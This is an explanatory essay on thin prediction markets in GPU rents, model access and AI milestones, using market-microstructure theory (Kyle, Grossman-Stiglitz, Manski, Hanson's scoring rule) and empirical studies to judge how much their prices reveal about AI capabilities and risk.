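# How well thin markets in AI compute, model access and AI milestones reveal AI capabilities and risks

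## What are these markets, and what makes one thin?

Kalshi is an American prediction market, an exchange for event contracts, which pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. In May 2026, Kalshi traders gave a 40% chance that Nvidia's B200, a chip used to train and run AI models, would rent for at least $5.91 an hour that Friday, Semafor reported. The 40% comes from the contract's price, which was about 40 cents for a payout of one dollar if the rent reached $5.91.

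Kalshi pays out on the rental figures of a data company called Ornn, so the 40% was the traders' joint estimate of what one index would show on one day. People hope to learn much more from prices like it. The CFTC, which regulates American futures markets, suggests in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) that futures on computing power would allow markets "to aggregate and reveal information about the future of the AI economy", quoting a paper by Federico Bandi. Other contracts bear on AI more directly, and pay according to which company has the best model or when the next model comes out. Most of these markets are thin, meaning that a small trade can move the price. How much they reveal about what AI systems can do and the dangers they pose depends on who trades, what those people know, and exactly what the contract pays for.

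### Capacity, access and milestones

The largest market by far is for computing capacity. A company that needs AI chips (GPUs) can rent them by the hour at the going rate (the spot market) or reserve them for longer. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* covers on-demand rentals and contracts of one month to five years. The sellers are giant cloud companies (hyperscalers) and smaller specialists (neoclouds) such as Crusoe and Nscale. The buyers are AI developers and other firms that run models on rented machines.

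Compute futures are contracts that fix a price today for computing capacity at a later date. They interest both sides of the rental market because CoreWeave, which rents out chips, loses when rents fall, while a startup that cannot afford a long reservation loses when they rise. Trading firms and speculators would join them for profit. CME Group (2026), the Chicago derivatives exchange, planned to open two such contracts on 5 October 2026, but *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that exchanges were still preparing their launches at the end of that month.

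The market for model access works differently. An AI company charges for use of its model by the token, a fragment of text, and customers' software sends requests to the model through a connection called an API. Businesses and programmers buy access because they need the output. The seller sets the prices without taking bids and may also set quotas, which cap how much each customer can use. There is very little betting on these prices. A Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives (2026) carried in August found almost no trading in Kalshi's contract on the average price of an OpenAI token, and Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, offered no token contracts.

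Milestone contracts pay out on AI events such as a benchmark score, the release of a named model by a certain date, or first place on a leaderboard. Most traders in prediction markets are private individuals, who trade to profit from an opinion or because they enjoy betting.

The B200 contract is structured like a milestone contract but covers the same subject as the capacity market. Kalshi intends it for businesses. Its announcement in Markets Media's *Kalshi Offers Compute Forward Curves* (2026) names neoclouds, data centers and hyperscalers with capacity to sell, and AI labs and other heavy users who want to lock in a price. The column in Advisor Perspectives suggests that few of them are using it. Their low participation matters for more than Kalshi's revenue, because these businesses are the most likely to know where rents are going.

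### How the contracts pay

On 6 August 2026 a Kalshi customer could pay 30 cents for the yes side of a contract on whether the H200, an older Nvidia chip, would rent for more than $5 an hour on average over the month. The contract pays one dollar if yes and nothing if no, according to *Kalshi’s CEO is racing to build a futures market* (Roberts, 2026), so the buyer gains 70 cents or loses 30. If she thinks the true chance is 45%, her expected gain is 0.45 × 70 − 0.55 × 30 = 15 cents per contract, so she should buy, and her buying tends to push the price up toward her estimate. If she thought the chance was 30%, she would expect to break even. This is why people conventionally read a price of 31 cents as a probability of 31%, a convention that *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (Jerfy, 2026) states formally.

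Reading a contract's price as a probability is slightly inaccurate. Katten and NERA's *Trading on Tomorrow* (2026) cautions that these implied probabilities reflect participants' preferences as well as their beliefs. A startup that rents H200s might pay 35 cents for a contract that it thinks has a 30% chance of paying $1, because the payout would come when its rental bills rose. The extra five cents is a risk premium, and reading the price as a forecast would overstate the startup's estimate by five percentage points.

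A yes/no contract also pays the same whether the H200 averages $5.01 or $9, so its price doesn't show how far above the threshold traders expect the rent to be. Exchanges address this by listing several contracts with different thresholds, called strikes. Robinhood's *Price of NVIDIA B200 compute in Q2* showed 71 cents for a rent above $5.27, 63 for above $5.87, 44 for above $6.07 and 5 for above $6.27. Subtraction turns these into a rough distribution, with a 39% chance of a rent between $6.07 and $6.27, only 8% between $5.27 and $5.87, and 29% for $5.27 or less. The dip between $5.27 and $5.87 is odd. Traders may have expected rents either to hold steady or to collapse. A more mundane explanation is that nobody had traded the lowest strike for a while and its price was stale, Jerfy's term for a price that hasn't changed despite new information.

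Futures pay in proportion to how far the price moves. CME Group (2026) sets the size of one contract at 730 GPU-hours, which is one chip running around the clock for an average month, and quotes the price in dollars per hour, so each one-cent move is worth $7.30. Suppose an AI company buys one B200 future at $6.00 and the index ends the month at $6.50. The company receives 0.50 × 730 = $365, which offsets the extra rent for one chip. If the index ends at $5.50 instead, the company pays out $365 but its rent is lower. Either way, it pays about $6.00 an hour for the chip, provided that its own rent moves with the index.

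The contract is settled in cash, as the CFTC expects most compute derivatives to be at first, because delivering computing capacity would be awkward. CME intends to list contracts for 36 consecutive months. If people trade the later months, the prices would show how rents are expected to change over three years.

### Order book, spread and depth

Behind any single quoted price stands an order book, the exchange's list of offers that nobody has yet accepted. An invented one for the $5.91 contract might look like this:

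| | Price | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to sell | 60¢ | 1,000 |
| | 47¢ | 500 |
| | 44¢ | 200 |
| Offers to buy | 38¢ | 150 |
| | 35¢ | 400 |

The lowest asking price is 44 cents and the highest bid is 38 cents. The six-cent gap between them is the bid-ask spread. Depth is the amount on offer near those prices, here 200 contracts for sale before the price rises to 47 cents. If the last trade was at 40 cents, a journalist could justify reporting the market's probability as 38%, 40%, 41% (the midpoint) or 44%.

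Now someone buys 700 contracts. She pays $323 (200 × $0.44 plus 500 × $0.47) and takes every offer below 60 cents. The midpoint jumps from 41 to 49 cents. An onlooker sees the implied probability rise by eight percentage points but can't tell whether the buyer had new information or was guessing. In a liquid market, where people can trade a lot quickly without moving the price much, the same order would barely change the midpoint.

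Market makers, the traders or algorithms that stand ready both to buy and to sell, sometimes lose money to people who know more about the outcome. Part of the spread compensates them for those losses, according to the classical theory described in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026).

### Four ways to be thin

People use "thin" for at least four conditions, and a market can suffer from one without the others.

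The simplest kind of thinness is a shortage of traders. When only a few take part, a single large one (a "whale") can set the price alone. But a market with few traders can still work well. Aldridge describes Vernon Smith's laboratory markets of 1962, in which a few traders who did not know one another's valuations reached nearly full efficiency almost at once. Efficiency there meant that the goods ended up with the people who valued them most, which does not show that the price was a good forecast.

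Journalists who call a market thin usually mean that its volume is low. Pew Research Center (2026) measures volume by counting each contract at its face value of one dollar, whatever the buyer paid, so 100,000 contracts bought at 4 cents count as $100,000 although the buyers put up $4,000. Kalshi's most popular compute market in August 2026 had a notional volume of slightly more than $100,000. All of Kalshi's GPU contracts together reached $4.4 million through 27 July, against $285,000 on Polymarket, according to Allium research figures that Roberts reports. The Block's *Kalshi and Polymarket's combined volume reaches all-time high in July* (2026) puts the two platforms' total volume for July at $50.6 billion, and Kalshi's GPU total to date was less than a ten-thousandth of that. *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals* (Armani, 2026) derives a weekly series of expected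 rents from Kalshi's ladders, but volume was so low that in some weeks the ladder gave no estimate.

A wide spread is a separate problem from low volume. An algorithm can quote 40 cents to buyers and 39 to sellers all day on a contract that nobody trades, which gives a narrow spread and no volume. After big news, trading surges while market makers pull their offers, so the spread widens. A narrow spread may also apply to only twenty contracts, so depth needs checking too.

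The fourth condition, few independent sources of information, is the hardest to detect because no exchange publishes a figure for it. *Polymarket and Kalshi now predict future GPU rental prices* (Denk and Shehdula, 2026) explains that both sites settle their GPU contracts on Ornn's index. If traders on both sites form their views from Ornn's dashboard, agreement between the sites is only one piece of evidence, though it is easy to count it as two. A thousand more traders using the same dashboard would raise the head count and the volume, and probably narrow the spread, without adding any information.

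Semafor notes that neither Ornn nor its competitor Silicon Data has access to the closely held contracts of the biggest players, such as Google and Meta. People who do know those contracts may not be allowed to trade, because the terms that Robinhood displays forbid trading by anyone with material non-public information about the rent. Fairness to other traders is a good reason for this rule, but the rule also keeps out some of the best-informed people.

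The market for computing capacity is large but produces little public evidence about prices, the opposite of a quiet event contract. Bandi's paper, which the CFTC cites, estimates that the computing equipment in place at the end of 2025 yields services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year. The CFTC's preliminary view is that prices are set mainly in opaque deals between two parties. Model access has many buyers and heavy daily use, but each company sets the list prices of its own models, so each price reflects one seller's judgment of costs and competition.

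Thickness also varies by question. Armani finds that by mid-August 2026, trading in contracts on companies' market value had reached $230 million across Kalshi and Polymarket, while trading in contracts on a few revenue and margin figures at the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom had reached $124,000. He regards those figures as the ones that would settle whether AI spending is paying off.

### Accuracy and how to score it

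A market aggregates information when its price is more accurate than any one participant's own estimate. Suppose the B200's rent will pass $5.91 if and only if a shipment of new chips arrives late and a large customer renews its lease. Outsiders treat these events as independent and give each a 50% chance, so they put the chance of both at 25%. One trader has learned that the shipment is late and another that the customer is renewing, so each puts the chance at 50%. Together, they know that the rent will pass $5.91. If a contract that pays $1 in that event stays at 50 cents, its price reflects only what one of them knew, but if trading moves it to 90 cents, the market has aggregated what they both know.

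Allium's research found that two days before a contract closed, Kalshi's estimate of the chip's rent was off by a median of 10%, which would be about 60 cents on a $6 rent. The evidence so far is less flattering than the "wisdom-of-the-crowd accuracy" Kalshi claims for its compute prices, but how bad that error is depends on how much Ornn's figure usually moves in two days. Denk and Shehdula set out to test whether the prices predict final rents or mainly follow current ones. That is the right comparison, because anyone can already use today's rent as a forecast.

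A single result is weak evidence of whether a yes/no contract was priced accurately. If the rent did reach $5.91 that Friday, the traders who said 40% were not necessarily wrong. To test the prices, we have to look at many contracts that traded at 40 cents and check whether about 40% of them paid out. Prices that pass this test at every level are well calibrated.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If someone forecasts 40% for an event that does not happen, 90% for one that does, and 70% for another that does not, the squared errors are 0.16, 0.01 and 0.49, and the score is their average, 0.22. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

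A forecaster can be well calibrated and know almost nothing. If 30% of a large batch of contracts pay out, a forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). Another forecaster says 90% for a quarter of the contracts and 10% for the rest. If each group pays out at the rate she forecast, she is equally well calibrated but scores 0.09, because she can tell the contracts apart. Both measures need many settled questions, and ten contracts on the same chip's rental price at different strike prices are closer to one question than to ten.

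### Capability, adoption, release timing and risk

Even an excellent score shows only that a price was a good forecast of what the contract paid on. That could be capability (what an AI system can do), adoption (how much people use AI and pay for it), or the date a company puts a model on sale. Risk, the likelihood and scale of harm, is different from all three.

Several factors affect chip rents. Semafor reported in May that the hourly price of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, the generation that includes the B200, had doubled since February. According to an analysis by Bandi that the CFTC quotes, rents depend partly on the cost of building and running data centers, including chips and electricity, and partly on how much customers gain from training and using models, which ultimately depends on how widely people adopt AI. More capable models could have raised rents by attracting more customers.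 A memory shortage, which Semafor lists among the causes of rising prices, could also have raised rents without any change in how capable the models are.

Milestone contracts are narrower and can mislead in their own way. If a company finishes a powerful model but holds it back because it finds the model dangerous, the price of a contract on its release by December falls toward zero, even though capability has increased and risk quite possibly has too. A leaderboard contract pays according to rank, so its price can stay the same while every model on the board improves.

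Compute contracts reveal least about risk. Compute rents could rise whether AI systems became safer or more dangerous, so a 40% chance of a $5.91 rent by Friday would be compatible with either.

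## How does a price gather information when few people trade?

The case for reading information out of prices goes back to Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which argued that the facts an economy depends on are scattered among its people and that no central office could ever collect them. For instance, a shipper knows which steamers will sail half empty. Prices let other people act on such facts without learning them. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce because a source of supply has failed or someone has found a new use for it. The price rises and users economize on tin, most of them without knowing why it became scarce.

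Hayek thought it significant that buyers need not know why a price has changed. That suits a startup deciding how many B200s to rent, but people who hope to learn about AI from the rental price want to know why it changed.

The tin story also depends on people acting on what they know. Tin merchants do this in the ordinary course of business. But someone has to choose to trade a contract on next month's chip rental prices, and may first have to spend money to learn anything about them.

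### Why a price cannot reveal everything

Suppose that a study of chip supply costs $10,000 and shows where rents are heading. If the price immediately reflected the study's findings, anyone could learn them from the price for free, and whoever paid for the study could never earn the money back. Nobody would then pay for the study, so the price would not reflect its findings, and the first person to commission it would make a profit. Grossman and Stiglitz proved in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that when information is costly, no equilibrium exists in which the price reveals all of it.

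Noise breaks the circle. In their model, each trader can pay a cost c to observe part of an asset's future return, or can save the money and watch the price. The supply of the asset also fluctuates at random, so people who only watch the price cannot tell whether a rise reflects good news or a shortage of sellers. The price gives away part of the news. Traders go on buying information until those who have paid for it do no better, after the cost, than those who have not. At that point, the share of the news that the price fails to reveal is

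1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here ρ is the correlation between the price and the news, a measures the traders' aversion to risk, and n measures the quality of the information, as the ratio of the variation in returns it explains to the variation it leaves unexplained. Cheaper or better information makes the price more revealing. The amount of noise does not appear in the formula. More noise hides more of the news, but it also makes the news more profitable to own, so more traders buy it, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

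The model's result that a quiet market should reveal as much as a busy one is less encouraging for thin markets than it first appears, because the model treats informed traders as a fraction of the population that can shrink smoothly toward zero as the noise dies down. If the formula calls for 1% of traders to be informed and the contract has thirty traders, the number of informed traders would have to be 0.3, which is impossible.

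Grossman and Stiglitz also found that trading dwindles when nearly everyone is informed or nearly no one is, because traders then hold almost the same beliefs. This makes low trading volume hard to interpret. Few people may trade a contract on whether a company will release a model on Monday because the company has already announced the date, or because it has never mentioned the model and outsiders know nothing about it.

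### One informed trader

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a market with exactly one informed trader, which is closer to the situation in a thin market. This insider knows the asset's final value. Everyone else knows only that the value follows a bell curve with mean p₀ and standard deviation s. Noise traders place orders unrelated to the value, and their combined order has mean zero and standard deviation u. Market makers see the sum of all orders but not who placed them, and competition forces them to set the price at the expected value given that sum.

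Suppose the market makers raise the price by an amount λ for each contract of net buying. If the insider buys x contracts, she expects to pay p₀ + λx for each and to earn x(v − p₀ − λx) in total, where v is the true value. Her profit is greatest at x = (v − p₀)/2λ. She stops there, although the expected price is still below v, because each further contract would raise the price of all the others. The market makers know that she trades this way and must choose the λ that makes their price right on average. Only one solution satisfies both sides:

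- price impact per contract: λ = s/(2u)
- the insider's order: x = (u/s)(v − p₀)
- her expected profit: su/2

The insider's order has the same standard deviation, u, as the noise traders' combined order. Half the variance in total orders therefore comes from her information, and observing the price halves the variance of outsiders' beliefs about v. This is true for any u. If the noise traders halve their orders, the insider halves hers to stay hidden among them, and the market makers move the price twice as much per contract.

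One CME compute futures contract covers 730 GPU-hours. Suppose traders expect the index to settle at $6.00 an hour, with a standard deviation of $0.50 ($365 per contract), and one trader knows it will settle at $6.50.

| | Quiet market (u = 20 contracts) | Busy market (u = 2,000 contracts) |
|---|---|---|
| Price impact of one contract | 1.25¢ an hour | 0.0125¢ an hour |
| Informed trader's order | 20 contracts | 2,000 contracts |
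| Expected price after her order | $6.25 | $6.25 |
| Her expected profit | $3,650 | $365,000 |

In both markets, the expected price ends up halfway between what everyone believed and what she knows, but her reward is a hundred times larger in one than in the other.

Suppose she doesn't know the answer yet, and a serious study (two analysts for a few months, plus some private price data) would cost her $100,000. That figure is an assumption, but any plausible cost falls between $3,650 and $365,000. In the busy market, the study would return more than three times its cost. In the quiet market, nobody would commission it, so the price wouldn't reflect anything it might have found. The study breaks even at u = 548 contracts.

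Thin trading therefore limits what a price reveals mainly by giving people less reason to gather information in the first place. The price can still reflect what people already know. A sales manager at a neocloud who has watched customers renew their leases all month has paid nothing extra for her knowledge, so $3,650 is enough reason to trade if the exchange's rules on inside information allow it. In Kyle's model, her trading moves a thin market as far toward the truth as a thick one. A thin market can also benefit from research done for thicker ones. A fund that studies chip supply in order to trade Nvidia shares can use the same study to trade a small futures contract at almost no additional cost.

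The one-half figure applies only to a single round of trading. When Kyle allows many rounds, the insider trades gradually, and in the limit of continuous trading the price reflects everything she knows by the close. Halfway through, it reflects only part of what she knows. *Strategic Trading in Informationally Complex Environments* (Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov, 2014) extends the single-round model to several strategic traders, whose information can overlap in almost any way, and still finds exactly one linear equilibrium.

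Other assumptions are harder to defend in a thin market. Kyle assumes that market makers compete until they earn no profit, and he doesn't explain how they would earn enough to take part. A contract with a single market maker, or none, has no such competition. Kyle also assumes that the insider is indifferent to risk, and he notes that extra noise would destabilize the price if she were not. Standard models also imply that large orders tend to carry information, but *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) found that large trades in Kalshi's political contracts were associated with prices further from the observed frequencies of outcomes. This pattern was not robust on Polymarket.

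### Whose belief is the price?

Kyle's insider knows the answer, but most people who trade AI contracts have only opinions. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) showed that the price can be far from the average of those opinions.

He imagines many traders who each have one dollar, care only about expected profit, and are too small to move the price individually. If the yes contract costs p, the no contract costs 1 − p. Traders who think the event more likely than p spend their whole dollar on yes, and those who think it less likely spend theirs on no. Let F be the share of traders whose belief is above p. Together they buy F/p yes contracts, while the others buy (1 − F)/(1 − p) no contracts. Every yes needs a matching no, so the two quantities must be equal, which happens only when F = p. At a price of 20 cents, exactly 20% of the traders believe the chance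 is above 20%.

This condition barely limits how far above or below 20% the beliefs lie. The average belief is lowest, at about 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, if the optimistic 20% of traders put the chance just above 20% and everyone else puts it at zero. It is highest, at about 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%, if the optimists are certain and everyone else puts the chance just below 20%. For any price p, the average belief can lie anywhere between p² and p + (1 − p)p = 2p − p². The range is narrow near the extremes (0.25% to 9.75% at a price of 5 cents) and widest at a price of 50 cents, where it runs from 25% to 75%.

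Unequal budgets make this worse. Manski points out that the condition then applies to dollars rather than people. Suppose that nine traders with $100 each put the chance of some AI milestone at 10%, and a tenth trader with $900 puts it at 60%. Half the money is on each side at any price between 10 and 60 cents, so the price settles at 50 cents, even though the traders' average belief is 15%.

*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, answered an early draft of the paper by denying that this matters. It said supporters of prediction markets had claimed the price is a good predictor of the event, and that Manski had offered no better way to pool what people know. The first point is fair, since whether prices predict well is an empirical question, and a price could be an excellent forecast without being an average of people's beliefs. But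 this defense is much stronger for a market with a long record than for a new contract on chip rents. When few contracts have settled, people fall back on theory to justify treating a price of 20 cents as a 20% probability.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, supplied a theory under which they may. They replace Manski's all-or-nothing bettors with cautious ones, who have what economists call logarithmic utility: losing half one's wealth hurts as much as doubling it pleases. Such a trader, with wealth w and belief q, buys

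w(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

contracts, or sells if the number is negative. With $1,000, a belief of 30% and a price of 20 cents, she buys 625 contracts for $125 and keeps the rest of her money out of the market. Because purchases and sales must cancel across all traders, w(q − p) must sum to zero, so the price is the average belief weighted by wealth. If rich and poor traders hold the same range of beliefs, it is the plain average. In the ten-trader example, the price would be 35 cents instead of Manski's 50.

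Wolfers and Zitzewitz got nearly the same result when they assumed traders had other degrees of caution. In simulations where beliefs spread over ten percentage points, price and average belief usually differed by less than one point. They also had rare data on individual beliefs, from a free contest in which about 1,300 people per game stated each American football team's chance of winning. Market prices for the same games were close to the average or median belief, though somewhat further from 50 cents. They call Manski's case a worst case, which seems right for an ordinary, busy market.

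These theories fit thin AI contracts less well. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn about prices close to zero or one, widely scattered beliefs, and constraints on trading volume, and a long-shot contract on a dramatic AI event could easily involve all three. Their model also leaves out hedging, which is what Kalshi designed its compute contracts for. Both theories also assume that no trader's order affects the price, which is untrue of a thin market by definition.

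Even when every assumption holds, averaging traders' beliefs cancels out their independent mistakes but does not combine their separate pieces of knowledge. In the earlier example of the late shipment and the renewed lease, two traders each put the chance at 50%, so a price equal to their average belief would stay at 50 cents, although together they know that the rent will pass the threshold.

To combine what they know, traders have to learn from one another's orders. For example, a trader who knows about a shipment sees someone buying at 50 cents, wonders what the buyer has heard, and raises her own estimate. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes the laboratory markets of Plott and Sunder (1988), which combined traders' scattered signals and identified a state that no single trader knew for certain. Later experiments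 suggested that this is more likely when traders have experience with the market and all know one another's payoffs.

### When only insiders know anything

People who learn from one another's orders also have reason to be suspicious of them. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 60% chance that a lab will release its next model by December, and someone offers to sell her the yes contract at 50 cents. The seller might work at the lab, so the offer is evidence that the release has been delayed. She lowers her estimate and declines, and she would reason the same way about an offer at 40 cents.

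In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved a general result now known as the no-trade theorem. Suppose that risk-averse traders have already made every exchange that benefits both sides, and then each receives some private news. If they are all rational and all know that the others are, the news can never lead them to trade. Each trader would take the other side's willingness to trade as evidence that the offer is a bad one, and would refuse it.

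A dealer's bid-ask spread widens as a market approaches this limit. A yes/no contract that starts at 50% illustrates the 1985 model by Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom that Aldridge describes. A share m of orders comes from people who know the outcome, and the rest are equally likely to be purchases or sales. The dealer breaks even by selling at (1 + m)/2 and buying at (1 − m)/2, so the spread equals m. If 10% of orders are informed, she quotes 45 and 55 cents. At 80% she quotes 10 and 90. At 100% she would have to quote zero and one dollar, and trading stops. Kyle's formulas have the same limit, because as u falls to zero, the price impact s/(2u) grows without bound and the insider's profit disappears.

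Real markets avoid the theorem's conclusion because some people trade for other reasons. A startup that hedges its compute rental bills, for example, accepts a small expected loss to better-informed traders. Milestone contracts have few natural hedgers, so they depend more on people who enjoy betting or overrate their own judgment. The problem is worst for contracts on release dates and unpublished test results, where nearly everyone with inside knowledge works for one company. An exchange that lets those employees trade will drive away the outsiders they would profit from. If it bars them, outsiders can trade safely with one another, but the price will reflect little beyond public information.

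Milgrom and Stokey hold that price changes can reveal private information even when nobody trades, but they leave it to other models to explain how the information gets into the price. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that they assume what they need to explain, since rational expectations in their sense means that every trader can already calculate the equilibrium price. The objection matters in practice for a thin market, because a quote changes only if a person or a program changes it, and on a neglected contract that may not happen for weeks.

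Exchanges can ease the problem by collecting orders and clearing them together, say once a day. Aldridge cites work by Ananth Madhavan (1992) showing that such an auction can let trading continue when differences in information would shut down a continuous market. The drawback is that no new price appears between auctions, and this may be serious. When Taiwan's stock exchange switched from frequent auctions to continuous trading in 2020, prices became noticeably more efficient for small and medium-sized companies.

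### A market maker that agrees to lose

The economist Robin Hanson proposed to do without willing losers by having a sponsor take their place. His logarithmic market scoring rule, an early automated market maker whose basic idea blockchain exchanges later reused, is a formula that will always quote a price for either side. Let Y be the number of yes contracts it has sold so far and N the number of no contracts. The formula keeps track of a single quantity:

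C(Y, N) = b ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

A trader pays the amount her purchase adds to C. The price of one more yes contract is e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b)), which starts at 50 cents and rises as people buy yes. The sponsor chooses b, which sets the depth of the market: the larger b is, the less each purchase moves the price.

If b = 1,000, a trader who believes the chance is 80% must buy 1,000 × ln 4 = 1,386 yes contracts to push the price from 50 to 80 cents. C rises from 1,000 × ln 2 = 693 to 1,000 × ln 5 = 1,609, so she pays about $916, or 66 cents per contract on average. She gains $470 if the event happens and loses the $916 if it doesn't. If she is right about the 80% chance, her expected profit is about $193. She has no reason to buy more, because the next contract would cost more than the 80 cents she thinks it is worth.

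The sponsor can lose at most b ln 2, which is $693 when b = 1,000. If the event happens, the sponsor owes Y dollars and has collected C(Y, N) − b ln 2. Since C is always larger than Y, the loss cannot exceed b ln 2. The same argument applies if the event doesn't happen, and the limit is the same for any number of traders. Later traders earn money only by improving on the price earlier traders left, so they all share the same fixed subsidy.

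An automated market maker lets an informed trader trade at any time, even when no one else is trading, and it accepts her trades however much she knows. The sponsor covers its losses, and so takes the role of the noise traders in Kyle's model, whose losses fund the informed trader's profits.

The subsidy pays for research only if it is large enough. With b = 1,000, a study that would move a sensible estimate from 50% to either 80% or 20% is worth $193 to whoever commissions it. For the $100,000 study to break even on this one contract, the sponsor would need to set b at about 519,000 and risk losing about $360,000. A government or large foundation could afford that for a few important questions, but nobody is likely to do it for hundreds of AI milestones.

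Choosing b is awkward in other ways. At b = 10, anyone can move the price from 50 to 80 cents for $9.16, even as a joke. At b = 100,000, the $916 that moved the price 30 cents in the example moves it less than half a cent. If nobody trades in a subsidized market, the price stays at 50 cents, which may not reflect anyone's opinion. Budgets also matter as much as they did for Manski. If the only informed trader is sure the probability is 80% but has just $200 to spend, she can raise the price only to 59 cents in a market with b = 1,000.

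A company that wanted to appear ahead of its rivals could likewise pay $916 to make the market show an 80% chance that it would reach a milestone first. Someone who knew that the right figure was 50% could expect to earn about $223 by pushing the price back, but only if she noticed the change. Even a generous subsidy doesn't give employees permission to trade on what they know, and it may not be enough to attract people who would have to leave their money in a contract for years.

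A subsidy also cannot correct an error that all the traders share. If they all rely on the same flawed rental index, a larger subsidy will pay them more to agree with it, and they will be right to agree because the contract's payout depends on that index.

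## Are prediction markets with little trading less accurate?

If the theory is right, a thin market can reflect what its traders already know but gives people little reason to find out more. Thin markets should then do worse than busy ones on questions that take research, and about as well on the rest. Most studies test the simpler question of whether prices are closer to outcomes in markets with more trading. Researchers have shown that a few dollars can move a thin market's price for weeks. It is much less clear that thin markets forecast worse when nobody is interfering with them, and two studies that measured liquidity in detail found, if anything, that they forecast better.

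### The Polymarket archive

Polymarket settles its trades on a blockchain, where anyone can read them. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) collects the complete record of Polymarket's first trading system, which ran from November 2022 to April 2026. The record contains 1.2 billion trades in 1.3 million markets. The total volume was $61 billion, or about $29 billion without the records generated by the platform's own routing addresses.

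Prices in the archive were close to the actual frequency of outcomes. On average, contracts that traded between 80 and 90 cents paid out about one cent more than they cost, and those below 10 cents paid out about a fifth of a cent less. But these averages weight every trade equally, so they mostly describe the busiest markets.

Makers post standing offers that other people accept, and the top 1% of maker addresses accounted for 84.1% of maker volume. That 1% is still about 12,000 addresses. The volume figure covers the platform's whole life, so it doesn't show how many of them quoted prices on any particular contract. But it suggests that a contract these makers ignore will be thin, however many people use the site.

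Qin and Yang compared the Brier scores (lower is better) of 1,019 settled yes/no markets, fewer than one in a thousand of the total, with the markets' estimated spreads and numbers of trades. A spread one cent wider went with a Brier score about 0.04 lower, and so better. Both differences are large, since answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 and the median estimated spread ranged only from 0.7 cents for cryptocurrency contracts to 1.6 cents for sports. The number of trades had no measurable effect.

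Qin and Yang argue that wide spreads deter casual bettors, leaving niche markets to specialists, while famous contracts with narrow spreads attract crowds who bet on sentiment.

### Specialists or easy questions?

The explanation is plausible, but Qin and Yang assert it without testing it, and some of their other results fit it poorly. Markets with more one-sided orders had worse Brier scores. Market makers usually treat one-sided orders as a sign of informed trading, so if specialists were improving the prices, we would expect these markets to have better scores. However, one-sided orders can also come from a crowd betting the same way.

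Qin and Yang also checked whether trades that looked informed were right. The first large trades in a market (at least $100) were on the winning side 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.2% for all trades. Runs of three or more large trades in the same direction did no better than average. These figures don't rule out a few excellent specialists. Qin and Yang's explanation predicts that large trades do better in markets with wide spreads, but they did not check this.

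A simpler possibility is that the markets with wide spreads were on easier questions. If 95% of contracts trading at 95 cents pay out and half of those trading at 50 cents do, both groups are perfectly priced, yet the first has a Brier score of 0.0475 and the second 0.25. Contracts at 5 cents and at 95 cents are both easy, and the hard ones lie in between, so the linear adjustment that Qin and Yang make for each market's average price cannot capture this difference. They describe markets with wide spreads as unusually uncertain, which would count against this explanation, but they give no figures to support that description.

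Timing could produce the same pattern. The score averages the squared errors of a market's prices over time, so a contract that people trade mainly in its last hours, when the result is nearly known, will score well whoever trades it.

A fairer test would compare markets with similar prices and similar time remaining, then use traders' blockchain addresses to check whether the people who win in markets with wide spreads also win elsewhere. Polymarket also created a useful experiment by introducing trading fees in stages, starting with cryptocurrency markets in January 2026 and reaching politics markets in March. Qin and Yang estimate that the fees widened spreads by 0.8 cents in their main group of markets, but they don't report whether accuracy changed.

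For now, the result is a correlation that could have several causes. It is also weak evidence about AI contracts, which probably had little influence on the regression. The archive puts them in its science and technology category, along with weather and space, and the measure of one-sided orders was largely unavailable for that category.

### Liquidity at TradeSports

An older study, Tetlock's *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency* (2008), found something similar and did more to rule out other explanations. Tetlock recorded the order books of TradeSports, an online exchange, about every half hour from March 2003 to October 2006. His sample covers 46,670 contracts on one-day events, such as a baseball game or the day's close of the Dow Jones index. Each contract paid $10 or nothing, and the exchange quoted prices on a scale of 0 to 100 points.

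Tetlock first tested calibration by measuring the favorite-longshot bias, bettors' common tendency to pay too much for unlikely events and too little for likely ones. His measure was the average return on contracts priced at 40 points or more minus the average return on cheaper ones, which would be zero if prices were well calibrated. For financial contracts, the difference was 6.1 points when spreads were one point or less, 2.2 for spreads between one and three, 0.4 for spreads between three and five, and 3.6 for wider ones. The 6.1-point figure is imprecise, with only 839 observations behind it, but the results don't suggest that narrow spreads improve calibration. Sports contracts showed the same pattern.

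Tetlock then asked how decisive the prices were, meaning how close they were to 0 or 100. If prices are well calibrated, a price near 0 or 100 is more informative about the outcome than a price of 50. Cause and effect are hard to separate because traders withdraw their offers when they expect news, so a market may become thin just before its price becomes informative. To separate them, he used trading in unrelated contracts. For example, heavy trading in ball games tended to go with thinner trading in stock index contracts, even though the games have no bearing on the Dow. When financial contracts became thinner for reasons like this, their prices became more decisive. In his example, a contract priced at 75 with a two-point spread would be priced at 83 with a four-point spread. The effect was weaker for sports contracts, where only depth made a clear difference.

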